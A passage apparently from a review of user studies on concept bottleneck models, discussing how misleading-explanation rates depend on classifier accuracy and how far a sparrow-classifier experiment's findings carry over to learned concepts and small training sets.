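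Some scores for how well explanations help people judge predictions partly depend on the classifier's accuracy. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people judged whether predictions about faulty products were correct and whether the explanations helped. An explanation counted as misleading if a person found it helpful but misjudged the prediction. The concept model had the lowest rate of misleading explanations, 3.1%. But if people believed every prediction and liked every explanation, this rate would equal the classifier's error rate. It would be 3% for a classifier that is right 97% of the time and 40% for one that is right 60% of the time, even if their explanations were equally good.

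*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) uses a cleaner design, varying the explanation and the decision separately. Each participant judged 60 cases, covering every combination of six scenarios, five types of concept and two decision outcomes.

### How far the results carry over

The sparrow experiment tested concepts under favourable conditions. It had only two classes and six named concepts, and Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that clearly showed all six features. Someone using LCBM on CIFAR-100 would have to work out the meaning of 20 unnamed concepts from example images and then consider 100 classes. The published version of UCBM uses an average of 42 concepts per ImageNet image, while people in an earlier study cited by Furby and colleagues preferred no more than 32. The benefit is therefore likely to be smaller for learned concepts, at least until someone has named them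 reliably. The sparrow display also showed only which concepts were present, so the experiment did not test whether people can use the weighted sum.

None of these studies tested whether people understand or use explanations differently when a model has learned from little data. The study of the sparrow classifier comes closest, since the classifier's decision layer learned six weights from 51 photographs. But its concept detectors learned from 28,470 concept labels on 4,745 photographs of other birds, and its CLIP backbone had learned from a far larger collection. Bogani and colleagues also did not train versions on more or fewer images, so their results cannot show how the amount of data affects how useful the concepts are.
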